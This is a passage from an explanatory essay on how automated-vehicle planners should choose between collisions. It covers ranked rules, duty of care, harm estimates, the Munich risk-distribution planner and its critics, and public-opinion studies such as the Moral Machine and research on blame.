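The three Stanford rules would instead have the car swerve into the oncoming car, because they rank pedestrians above vehicles. The duty-of-care approach doesn't rank groups of people, and it protects the other driver because that driver has no part in the conflict. Gerdes also changed his view of traffic law. The earlier Stanford work suggested treating traffic law as a cost, because human drivers routinely drive slightly over the speed limit and other drivers expect them to. In the interview with Stanford HAI, he sees no legal basis for automated cars to do the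 same.

Gerdes gives moral and practical reasons for not involving other people in a crash. Drivers who obey the law expect to travel safely, and a car that swerves into them breaks that understanding. A controller also cannot know how everyone will react or how badly an impact will hurt them, so it may injure an uninvolved person without saving anyone. In his 2023 talk, *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes proposed the duty of care as the main safety goal for the whole design, including how the car keeps a lookout and controls its speed.

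The approach gives a clear answer in the case people ask about most often, and it doesn't require estimating whose injuries would be worse. But the argument from fairness is weaker when the pedestrian is also blameless. Gerdes describes resolving the conflict with the person who created it, but a small child who runs into the road has hardly broken a social contract, and D'Amato and colleagues recognise that the car's own error can create the hazard. In both cases, the rule still protects the oncoming driver over the pedestrian, and the only justification left is that the car should not involve more people in a crash.

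The rule also seems too strict about property. D'Amato and colleagues say the car will not intentionally create a second collision to resolve the first. Taken literally, this would stop it from scraping an empty parked car to avoid killing a pedestrian. Most people would probably want it to do so, as the three Stanford rules require. An exception for unoccupied objects would fix this, provided the car can tell whether anyone is inside.

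Required clearances cause a similar problem. If the duty of care requires 1.5 metres of clearance from an oncoming car and swerving around a pedestrian would leave 1.2 metres, the planner rejects the swerve and the car hits the pedestrian, although the swerve would have touched nobody. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that an overly cautious distance can leave the car no way to avoid a collision, so they want the required distance to be smaller than those in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

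Many people think it is right to divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a track with one, even though that one person was not in danger before. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, asks how someone who accepts this can justify a rule that automated vehicles should not swerve. Uncertainty is part of an answer, since the outcomes in the trolley example are certain and a car's controller can only estimate them. But that would justify caution about swerving more than an absolute ban, especially if the car could save several people at a small risk to one.

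If perception fails while a collision is imminent, D'Amato and colleagues want the planner to assume that the hazard is still there, even if its position is unknown. This requirement might have helped in the Cruise crash, where the software lost track of the pedestrian.

### Misclassified objects and rules of equal rank

Ranked rules depend on correct labels. If the software labels a person in a wheelchair as an object, the last of the three Stanford rules applies to that person instead of the first, and the car may hit them to avoid a parked van. Under a weighted sum, the same mistake also lowers the penalty for hitting the person, but a severe enough violation can still affect the car's choice.

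Replacing labels with probabilities creates the opposite problem, because the car can then overreact to a small chance that an object is a person. Suppose an object in the lane is 99% likely to be a plastic bag and 1% likely to be a person, and the car can avoid it only by hitting an oncoming vehicle. Under a strict ordering that puts pedestrians first, the car accepts no added chance of hitting one, so it hits the vehicle. If the car instead weights hitting a pedestrian at 10 and hitting a vehicle at 1, the weighted risk is 0.1 (0.01 × 10) for driving on and 1 for swerving, so it drives on. With a pedestrian weight of 1,000, chosen to keep pedestrians first, the weighted risk of driving on rises to 10, and the car hits the vehicle.

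The designer can set the car to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but people whom the software recognises poorly, such as wheelchair users, are more likely to fall below it. The duty-of-care approach depends less on labels because it protects every road user, but the car still has to distinguish road users from rubbish.

Ranking also doesn't settle what the car should do when it must choose between two people of the same rank. Under Censi and colleagues' definition, if one path is worse for the first pedestrian and the other is worse for the second, neither path is better. The designer can combine the two scores in a weighted sum, but this brings back the weights that ranking was meant to avoid. Giving every person equal weight is the obvious choice, and some laws forbid weighing personal traits such as age.

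Even with equal weights, the car's choice of path can depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose one path passes 0.5 metres too close to one pedestrian, and another passes 0.4 metres too close to each of two pedestrians at the same moment. Adding the violations gives 0.5 and 0.8, so the car takes the first path. Counting only the worst violation gives 0.5 and 0.4, so the car takes the second and endangers two people.

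Hajieghrary and colleagues' controller counts only the worst violation in each tier at each moment, which keeps the problem small enough to solve quickly. It also applies its collision constraints to only three other road users at a time and puts pedestrians, vehicles and the road edge in the same top tier. These shortcuts are reasonable in a prototype, but they would matter a great deal in a crash near a crowded bus stop.

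*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, puts rules into ranked groups and lets the designer treat the rules in each group as equal or give more weight to vulnerable road users. An algorithm then compares the ranking with people's preferences between recorded paths and swaps groups wherever that improves the match. This can reveal a ranking that most people dislike, but the result depends on which situations people see. If the recordings contain few crashes, people's choices will mostly reflect ordinary driving.

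### Driving models without explicit rules

The methods so far let a designer find and change the pedestrian rule, but an end-to-end driving model has no such rule. It is a neural network that learns from examples to turn sensor data directly into a path or driving commands, and its priorities are spread across a very large number of learned parameters. If the car swerves into an oncoming vehicle, engineers cannot simply look up which priority the model compromised. By contrast, Hajieghrary and colleagues' controller records how far it relaxes each rule in every cycle. In their simulations, it relaxed the collision rule in 2.5% of steps and the route rule in about 17%.

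Designers can regain control by having the network propose several paths and letting explicit rules choose among them. They can then rank collisions as before, but only among the proposed paths. If the network proposes 15 paths that all hit a pedestrian, the rules will select the least bad one, even if another path would have avoided the pedestrian. A separate verifier with its own stopping path, as in fail-safe planning, gives the car at least one option that doesn't come from the network.

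Researchers are also adding traffic rules to learned systems. *SafeAuto* (2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to rewrite rules from the California Driver Handbook in a fixed form that states what the driver should or should not do, under which conditions, and with which exceptions. GPT-4o then translates these sentences into logical formulas that software can check. This is much faster than writing hundreds of formulas by hand, but people still need to review the results. If GPT-4o omits an exception, the formula could forbid the only manoeuvre that would prevent a crash.

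The 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes a planner that looks up the traffic rules for the current scene and removes any manoeuvre that would break them. In a no-passing zone, for example, it disables lane changes for overtaking. This keeps ordinary driving legal but makes every traffic rule a hard constraint, so the car cannot cross a no-passing line to avoid a pedestrian unless the designer adds an exception for imminent collisions. Driver's handbooks cover no-passing lines and pedestrian safety separately and seldom specify which takes priority, so the designer has to decide.

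## Choosing between collisions by estimated harm

A designer can have the car's software estimate the harm on each available path and take the path with the least. This lets the car distinguish a mild collision with one vehicle from a severe collision with another. Ranked rules prioritize avoiding pedestrians over avoiding vehicles, but ignore how badly each collision would hurt people. With harm estimates, the designer still has to decide how much each kind of harm counts and whether it matters who suffers it.

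### The bus on the bridge

Goodall gives a simple formula for the expected severity of a path *X*:

*f*(*X*) = Σ *s*(*x*) × *P*(*x* | *X*)

Here *x* is a possible outcome, *s*(*x*) is its severity and *P*(*x* | *X*) is its probability if the car takes path *X*. For each path, the car multiplies the severity of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the path with the lowest total.

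Goodall gives the example of a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash. It can hit the bus head-on, which would cause a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works only if the bus swings back. If the bus doesn't swing back, it hits a corner of the car, which is more dangerous than a full frontal crash. Goodall gives no numbers, so the severities below are illustrative.

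| Path | Outcome | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the bridge | Severe crash (80) | 80 |
| Hit the bus head-on | Moderate crash (50) | 50 |
| Squeeze past | No crash (0) with probability *q*, otherwise a severe crash (90) | 90 × (1 − *q*) |

Squeezing past the bus has a lower expected harm than the head-on crash only if 90 × (1 − *q*) is below 50, so *q*, the chance that the bus corrects its course, has to exceed about 44%. Goodall thinks the bus has drifted too far for a correction to be likely. If *q* is 10%, squeezing past scores 81, slightly worse than leaving the bridge, so the car hits the bus head-on, which scores 50.

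The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If the designer rates the head-on crash at 60, a 34% chance of correction is enough to justify squeezing past. The table also assumes that a correction helps only a car that has moved to the right. If a correction would also save a car braking in its own lane equally well, the head-on score becomes 50 × (1 − *q*), and squeezing past is never the better choice.

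Goodall considers estimating the probabilities the hardest technical problem and setting the severities the hardest moral one. The severity of 50 has to combine harm to the people in the car and the bus, and he asks whether it should change if the bus is empty or full of children. He would start with rules that most people accept, which prefer injury to death and property damage to injury, and put vulnerable people first. Where two paths would cause similar injuries, he suggests using a separate safety measure, which could start from the value-of-life estimates that doctors use to allocate organs. He wants developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists to agree on the standard openly, because a manufacturer has a commercial reason to give too much weight to its own passengers.

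### Estimating an injury before it happens

The controller has a few hundredths of a second to estimate severity, so it needs a simple model. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from the sudden change in speed that each party undergoes in the collision. For road user 1 it is

Δ*v*₁ = *m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂) × √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 2*v*₁*v*₂ cos *α*)

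where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two approach each other. The lighter party takes the larger share of it. If a 1,500 kg car and a 12,000 kg bus meet head-on at 30 km/h each, the car's speed changes by 53 km/h and the bus's by only 7.

A second formula turns this change into harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

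*H* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*₂))

The coefficient *c*₂ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the model to NHTSA crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. They treated harm as the probability of at least a serious injury.

The curve is steep in the middle, so small errors in speed can change the estimated risk a lot. With made-up coefficients of 6 for *c*₀, 0.1 per km/h for *c*₁ and zero for *c*₂, the car's occupant has a 34% chance of serious injury in the crash with the bus. If the sensors misjudge the bus's speed by up to 10 km/h, the estimate could be anywhere from 17% to 56%. The car also cannot reliably detect how many people are in the bus or who is wearing a seat belt. Geisslinger and colleagues give no figures for how closely their model's predictions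 match real injuries.

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately exclude personal characteristics such as sex and age, in line with ethics committees and the law in many countries. Goodall cites an analysis of US fatal crashes by Leonard Evans, which found that if two drivers crash in identical cars, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car with facial recognition could use such facts to predict injuries better, but it would then choose victims by sex and age. Geisslinger and colleagues also refuse to rank death against a lifelong disability.

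Crash data can introduce unintended discrimination. Geisslinger and colleagues made their model treat left and right impacts on a vehicle alike, because the crash records would otherwise have biased it against front-seat passengers. The bias probably arises because the passenger seat is often empty, so crashes on that side injure fewer people on average. A planner using the biased estimates would favor hitting the passenger's side, even when someone was sitting there.

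Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm. For each path, the planner calculates the risk to every road user at each moment and keeps the highest value. Adding the risks from all moments would count the same possible crash many times.

### Why the lowest total is not enough

Suppose a self-driving car is about to pass a cyclist on a narrow road. On path X, it keeps to its lane and passes closely, which exposes the cyclist to a risk of 0.010 and the car's occupant to none. On path Y, it moves towards the oncoming lane, which exposes the cyclist and the occupant to a risk of 0.006 each.

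| | Cyclist | Occupant | Total | Difference | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path X | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Path Y | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.006 |

A car that minimises total harm picks X. A car that equalises risk, or one that protects whoever is worst off, picks Y. The case for Y is that the cyclist should not carry all of the danger of a trip that benefits only the occupant. But Y causes a fifth more harm overall.

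Equality and concern for the worst-off also give bad results if the designer relies on either alone. A planner that minimizes only inequality would choose an estimated harm of 0.009 to each of two people over 0.003 to one and 0.001 to the other, although the second option is safer for both. A planner that minimizes only the harm to the worst-off person would choose 0.0099 to each of ten people over 0.010 to one, which makes the total almost ten times higher.

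### A planner that combines five principles

Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich concluded that no single principle was enough and combined several. Their planner calculates everyone's risk on each possible path, sorts the paths into four levels of validity, and chooses only from those in the best level available.

One requirement for a valid path is that its risk stays within a maximum acceptable level. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed that level and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. Among valid paths, the planner chooses the one with the lowest total penalty for risk, discomfort and slow progress. It may exceed the risk limit only when no valid path remains, and it then ignores comfort and progress and minimises the risk penalty alone.

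That cost has four parts:

| Principle | What the planner calculates |
|---|---|
| Lowest overall risk (*B*) | The average risk across all road users |
| Equality (*E*) | The average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| Priority for the worst-off (*M*) | The greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power *γ* of at least 1 |
| Responsibility (*R*) | A discount on the risk of people who helped to create the danger |

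The complete formula is

cost of risk = *w*₁*B* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*M* − *w*₁*R*

where the weights *w* set how much each principle matters. For the cyclist, *B* is 0.005 on path X and 0.006 on path Y, while *E* is 0.010 and 0. If those were the only two terms, the planner would choose Y whenever equality had more than a tenth of the weight of overall risk.

The responsibility discount lies between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.3, a risk of 0.010 to a pedestrian who ran out against a red light counts as 0.007. Geisslinger and colleagues want the planner to consider whether someone broke a traffic rule and whether they had room to avoid the collision, as a driver approaching from behind usually does. They also give all motorists a small discount, regardless of how well each one drives, because heavy vehicles create most of the danger on the road. One purpose of the responsibility discount is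 to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of automated cars knowing that the cars will stop.

The discount stays below 1 so that the planner always gives some weight to that person's risk. But the formula Geisslinger and colleagues published divides *B* by the number of road users and does not divide *R*. With two road users and a discount of 0.6, the pedestrian's risk would count as 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 times its real size, so endangering them would improve a plan's score. Dividing both terms by the same number fixes this, and the formula may just contain a slip. Responsibility is also hard to judge from outside. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

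The tests compared the planner with a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. They used 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and some written to be dangerous. The tests left out the principle of responsibility because the simulated road users follow fixed paths and do not react to the car. The other principles had equal weight.

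Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison uses the 100 highest for each group. Both planners that accounted for risk reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The simulated crashes mostly followed the same pattern, but the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Nobody has therefore shown that reducing pedestrians' and cyclists' estimated risk in this way would reduce their injuries.

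### When the principles conflict

Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the planner in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they argue that the planner uses some ethical principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

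The cyclist example supports the second point. Suppose the worst crash on path X would do 0.5 of harm to the cyclist, and the worst crash on path Y, a head-on collision, would do 0.6 to the occupant. If *γ* is 1 and all the weights are equal, the costs are 0.515 for X and 0.606 for Y, so the planner passes close to the cyclist. If *γ* is 10, the costs are about 0.016 and 0.012, so it gives the cyclist more room. Changing an exponent that looks like a technical detail therefore reverses the decision. At the lower setting, the term meant to protect the worst-off leaves the cyclist with all the risk, because it depends on how bad a crash could be but not on how likely it is.

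"Worst-off" also means something different in the planner than it did for John Rawls, the philosopher from whom Geisslinger and colleagues take the idea. Rawls was concerned with how a society's basic institutions affect the life prospects of its least advantaged members. Applying his idea to the most severe injury a car could cause in the next few seconds requires a separate argument.

The principles were combined to correct one another, so conflict between them is not by itself a fatal objection. But choosing the weights then amounts to making the ethical decision. Geisslinger and colleagues recommend no values for the weights or for the maximum acceptable risk, and leave both to public agreement. Kirchmair and Paulo also hold, in a book that Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*, that the public has to decide whom a car should save. Values of *w*₁, *w*₂ and *γ* are hard for the public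 to debate, but a designer could at least publish what the car does in a few dozen concrete cases under each proposed setting.

Later work has mostly changed other parts of the method. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) builds on the Munich planner and improves the neural network that predicts where road users will go. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes judging paths by how well they fit human reasons. This could include concerns that an injury estimate misses, such as a cyclist's wish not to be frightened by a close pass.

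### Whose view of the risk?

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that two road users can face different risks from the same manoeuvre. In a collision between a car and a truck, the people in the car usually suffer more. Road users may also have different information. A self-driving car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot can see that driver, who may not know the car is there.

They say the Munich planner accounts for neither difference. They are right about knowledge, since the planner accounts only for its own uncertainty. They overstate the problem with severity, because the formula for the change in speed already assigns a higher estimated harm to the lighter party.

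Their own planner has three settings for minimising risk. The egoistic setting counts only the risk to the self-driving car, the altruistic setting counts only the average risk to the others, and the collective setting takes the mean of the two. In all three, the planner also tries to follow the planned route at the planned speed. To estimate severity, the software covers each vehicle's outline with a row of circles and gives every pair of circles its own severity function. A front circle hitting a side circle can therefore count as more severe than one hitting a rear circle.

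The researchers simulated 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging traffic and 65 recorded on a US highway. They ran each one seven times, once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the other two, varying how uncertain other drivers were about the car's next move. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting increased the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7% and reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%.

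At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left before the oncoming vehicle arrived, while the collective car waited. Across all the T-junction scenarios, this courtesy slowed the collective car very little: it covered 51.7 to 52.0 metres on average, compared with 52.3 for the egoistic car. In a merging scenario, the collective car pulled into a narrow gap if the other drivers could predict its movements well. Otherwise, it dropped back to a larger gap.

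The altruistic setting did worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk without making other people consistently safer than the collective setting did. This is evidence against designing a car to sacrifice itself by default.

The collective setting produced the lowest collective risk, which is less surprising because it minimises that quantity. The percentages also come from the planner's own estimates, which rest on several simplifications. The other vehicles did not react to the car. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models that predict it are still at an early stage. The software that predicted traffic often produced physically impossible movements, which the researchers replaced with a simpler forecast. The severity calculation used kinetic energy and the point of contact but no injury data.

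The collective setting also leaves all the risk with the cyclist, because it scores path X at 0.005 and path Y at 0.006 and therefore picks X. Considering everyone's perspective reduces the total risk, but distributing that risk fairly requires a separate term in the score.

### Hitting the rider with the helmet

A car that minimises harm will sometimes aim for the people who have protected themselves best. Goodall's example is a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so the car hits that one. By the same reasoning, it would hit the vehicle with the better safety rating. If it measured harm in money, it would hit the cheaper vehicle.

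The philosopher Patrick Lin describes a similar case in the World Economic Forum's *How self-driving cars can crash ethically*. A couch falls off a truck in front of a self-driving car on a freeway, and another truck tailgating the car makes braking too dangerous. The car can swerve into an SUV that would probably withstand the impact or into a sedan that might not. Lin objects that either choice targets a class of vehicle that did not cause the danger.

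The fear that people would stop wearing helmets seems exaggerated, because a helmet helps in every crash and a rider would hardly ever meet a car that had to choose between two motorcyclists. A better objection is that it would be unfair to make riders targets because they had paid for protection and put up with wearing it.

A designer can respond by leaving helmets and safety ratings out of the harm estimate, but more people would then die. If a rider's chance of dying is 25% with a helmet and 40% without, a car that ignores helmets and hits either rider equally often kills 32.5% of the riders it hits, compared with 25% if it always hits the one with the helmet. Since the choice would arise so rarely, the extra deaths are probably justified by having a rule that doesn't penalise caution.

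Vehicle mass is harder to leave out, because it determines how the impact is divided between the vehicles. Suppose the self-driving car weighs 1,500 kg, the SUV 2,400 kg and the sedan 1,200 kg, and the closing speed is 30 km/h.

| Vehicle hit | Its change in speed | Self-driving car's change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| SUV | 11.5 km/h | 18.5 km/h |
| Sedan | 16.7 km/h | 13.3 km/h |

A selfish planner hits the sedan, as does one that equalises the changes in speed, while an altruistic planner hits the SUV. So even without information about safety ratings, the way a designer distributes risk determines which driver is hit.

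Most people already accept that a car may swerve into another vehicle to avoid a pedestrian, which means choosing to hit the people who are better protected. A car that hits a motorcyclist with a helmet to spare one without makes the same kind of choice. One reason to treat the cases differently, from Geisslinger and colleagues, is that motorists create most of the danger on the road and owe something to the people they endanger. That reason doesn't apply to the motorcyclists, because neither creates more danger than the other.

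### Acting on poor estimates

Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, doubts that cars can predict harm well enough to choose between victims. In Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015), he asks how a car would know what another driver will do next, or how many people are in the next vehicle and what condition they are in. He would rather give weights to general rules, such as slowing down, avoiding people, avoiding obstacles and staying in the lane. This approach would fail in some crashes, but he thinks it would bring the larger benefits of automation sooner.

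Simple rules also rely on estimates. A designer who makes braking the default has judged that it does the least harm on average, and Smith's rules need weights too. Engineers can check a general judgement against thousands of past crashes, whereas an estimate made during a crash depends on what the sensors detect at the time.

The two approaches can work together if the car leaves its default only for a clear benefit. In the bridge case, the default could be to stay in the lane. If each score could be wrong by 20% either way, leaving the bridge scores between 64 and 96 and staying scores between 40 and 60, so the car can safely rule out leaving. If the bus has a 50% chance of correcting, squeezing past scores 45, or between 36 and 54, so the car cannot reliably tell whether it is better than staying. A designer who requires an improvement of at least 20 points over staying would let the car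 squeeze past only if the chance of correction exceeded two-thirds.

Such a margin also protects people from erratic steering when an estimate fluctuates between two values. But it favours whoever the default already protects. If braking in the lane usually puts the risk on pedestrians, requiring strong evidence before the car does anything else keeps that risk on them.

### Are the dilemmas too rare to matter?

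Some specialists in law and ethics agree with Templeton that forced choices between victims will hardly ever occur. Smith used a version of the trolley problem in 2012, but by 2015 he thought the subject had become overhyped. The question he heard most from journalists, regulators and academics was whom a car should kill, and a working group he belonged to briefly listed the problem among the most significant barriers to full automation. He thinks it is more important to decide how safe automated cars must be before they replace human drivers, given that tens of thousands of people die on US roads each year. He also points out that automatic emergency braking, which could in principle face the same dilemmas, was already on sale and saving lives.

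Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that the trolley problem misrepresents the choices a self-driving car makes. The car makes a long series of choices on incomplete information, whereas the person at the trolley switch makes one choice and knows exactly what will follow. Roff expects such cars to use a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the car keeps a set of probabilities about its surroundings and picks the action with the best expected reward over time. The engineers define the reward, so they must first know what counts as a good result. They cannot get that answer from the trolley problem, because philosophers still disagree about it.

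Roff is replying to Lin, who defends such thought experiments because they isolate one question at a time, such as whether numbers matter or whether killing is worse than letting die. Lin also argues that programmers bear more responsibility than a startled driver because they have time to think. *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars* presents the assumption that automated driving will lead to such dilemmas as the dominant view in the debate, and Himmelreich as a dissenter.

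Roff is right that a car never faces the trolley problem as philosophers describe it, but uncertainty doesn't remove the value judgement. Solving the bridge case requires judging how severe each outcome would be as well as how likely it is, and so does defining a reward that extends over time. Roff also wants engineers to make their trade-offs explicit. She disagrees with Lin mainly about whether extreme cases are a good way to discover what those trade-offs should be. Extreme cases can reveal a rule that nobody would defend, as the helmet example does, but they are a poor guide to what a car should do on an ordinary street.

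Routine driving is the best reason to care about how a car distributes risk. In *IEAI's Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, the Munich institute for AI ethics that funded the 2022 planner notes that even routine choices, such as how much distance to keep, expose some road users to more risk than others. Each shift in risk is tiny, but a fleet repeats it constantly. Suppose a fleet's cars pass a cyclist every two miles, and its designers choose a slightly narrower gap that raises the chance of injury by one in 10 million per pass. Over 100 million miles, roughly what Waymo's cars drove in seven months, the narrower gap would injure five more cyclists. By comparison, last-second choices may decide the severity of only two or three crashes a year in the same fleet.

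The company might not notice those five injuries. At Waymo's reported rate, its cars would have about nine injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists over that distance anyway, and chance alone could easily raise or lower that count by three. It could take more than a year of crash records to show that the gap was too narrow, so the designers have to estimate the harm before they choose the gap.

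## What people judge acceptable, and whether a controller can learn it

Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights in their planner for the public to agree on, and Censi and colleagues wanted a public debate to settle the priorities for safety and liability. Designers who take this advice need to know what the public thinks. Psychologists have studied this by describing crashes to people and asking what the car should do or who deserves the blame.

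### Approving of a car without wanting to buy it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys of US residents, with 1,928 participants in all. In the first survey, 76% of the 182 participants thought it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved.

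In the third survey, some participants imagined that a family member was in the car with them. They still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale, but few wanted to own a car that would make it. On a scale of 1 to 100, the median likelihood of buying a car that minimises deaths was 19, compared with 50 for one that protects its passengers even if that kills 10 or 20 pedestrians.

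Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer has a reason to prefer a car that protects its passengers. Governments often solve such problems by law, but participants disliked that solution. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that requiring cars to minimise deaths could increase deaths overall, because people would take longer to switch to safer cars. They also warned that these were early reactions to a new issue and might not last.

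The reluctance to buy may partly reflect how the surveys presented the risk. Participants imagined a crash in which the car was certain to kill them, and in some versions their child as well. A real buyer would face a tiny change in a risk that is already small. If the setting added one chance in ten million of dying each year, few buyers would think much about it until a news story described such a death.

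The surveys also asked about buying a car, but robotaxi passengers don't choose the car's settings. The company does, and it has a similar incentive to protect passengers over pedestrians, because passengers are its paying customers.

### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Users of the Moral Machine faced 13 dilemmas per session. In one, a car's brakes have failed, and the user must choose between killing three elderly people who are crossing against the signal and killing the car's three passengers. The dilemmas varied in nine factors, including how many people would die, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally.

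Because several factors changed at once, the researchers used conjoint analysis, which estimates each factor's effect while averaging over the others. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old, so they saved the young in roughly three out of four such choices.

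The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It was stronger in a Southern cluster, which consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for saving women and physically fit people. All three clusters had a similarly weak preference for saving pedestrians over passengers.

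Respondents in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. The researchers suggest that these respondents are used to seeing people break rules without punishment. The Munich planner can give less weight to the risk to someone who broke a traffic rule. A reduction that seems fair in Munich might therefore seem harsh in a city where jaywalking is common.

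The respondents were volunteers who found the website, so they don't represent their countries. The results get some support from the finding that respondents in countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers more similar to those of Americans, with a correlation of 0.49. But that correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between countries.

Awad and colleagues don't argue that governments must follow the results. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with the strong preference for saving the young. The researchers expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children in a dilemma, so they advise policymakers who take the German position to be ready to explain it.

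### Letting people choose equality

The Moral Machine gave users no way to answer that age shouldn't count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this omission explains the apparent preference for treating people unequally. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and one that does the reverse, and 87.7% chose to save women. The others could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did.

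In a reply published alongside the article, the Moral Machine team objected to the wording. The first two options mentioned killing, but the third, equal treatment, did not, although a car that treats everyone equally still kills somebody. Bigman and Gray had already tested a version with 843 people in which the equality option said that the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose equality for sex, fitness and status, but 53.1% now preferred to save people who obeyed the law. The Moral Machine team noted that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

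The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who had set a slider for each factor after finishing their dilemmas. The middle of the slider meant equal treatment. Each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference, based on their earlier choices, and this starting position may have influenced where they left it. But for each factor, the results were similar among users who had moved the slider.

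| Whom to save | Moral Machine dilemmas | Moral Machine sliders | Bigman and Gray, with an equality option |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people or fewer | More | More | More |
| Young or old | Young | Young | Equal (about 80%) |
| Law-abiding or not | Law-abiding | Law-abiding | Depends on the wording |
| Women or men | Women, weakly | Equal | Equal |
| Fit or unfit | Fit, weakly | Equal | Equal |
| High or low status | High | Equal | Equal |

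When people have the option to treat everyone equally, they mostly want a car to ignore sex, fitness and status. Bigman and Gray point out that a car can do this by not detecting such traits. People also want the car to save more people over fewer, whichever method researchers use to ask. On age and lawbreaking, people's answers depend on the method, so a designer can't claim clear public support for either considering or ignoring them.

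A car that gives children and adults equal weight in a crash still needs to tell them apart so that it can slow down near children, who are more likely to run into the road. The Santa Monica crash illustrates this need.

### Blaming the human and the machine

Most people will judge an automated car only after a crash, when the usual question is who was at fault. Awad, Levine et al. (2020) studied this question for cars in which a human and a machine share control. One drives, and the other monitors and can step in. In a missed intervention, the driver is about to hit a pedestrian and the monitor fails to correct the mistake. In a bad intervention, the driver is on a safe course and the monitor swerves into a pedestrian. The pedestrian dies in both cases.

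Participants used a 100-point scale to rate how much each party was to blame and how far it had caused the death. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same work, gives the combined averages for the first study, which had 786 participants. After a bad intervention, the monitor who caused the crash received most of the blame, with 87 points for a human and 84 for a machine.

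People blamed the human more than the machine after a missed intervention, in which both made a mistake. When the machine drove and the human monitored, blame averaged 73 for the human and 57 for the machine. With the roles reversed, it averaged 78 for the human and 53 for the machine.

People also blamed the machine less for the same error when a human was monitoring it. In the second study, a fully automated car that failed to avoid a pedestrian received an average blame rating of 75.6, compared with 59.5 for a machine with a human monitor. A manufacturer could therefore attract less blame by keeping a human nominally in charge, even though that person often couldn't react in time.

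The size of this effect outside the experiments is unclear. Across the five studies of missed interventions, people gave the human between 2.6 and 17.5 points more than the machine. The smallest difference came from the largest study, which had 2,000 participants. Another small difference came from dilemmas in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, where it is less obvious what counts as a mistake.

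The Tempe crash resembles a missed intervention, because neither Uber's software nor the operator braked in time. Awad and Levine note that press coverage focused on the distracted operator. They worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers in such cases, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed.

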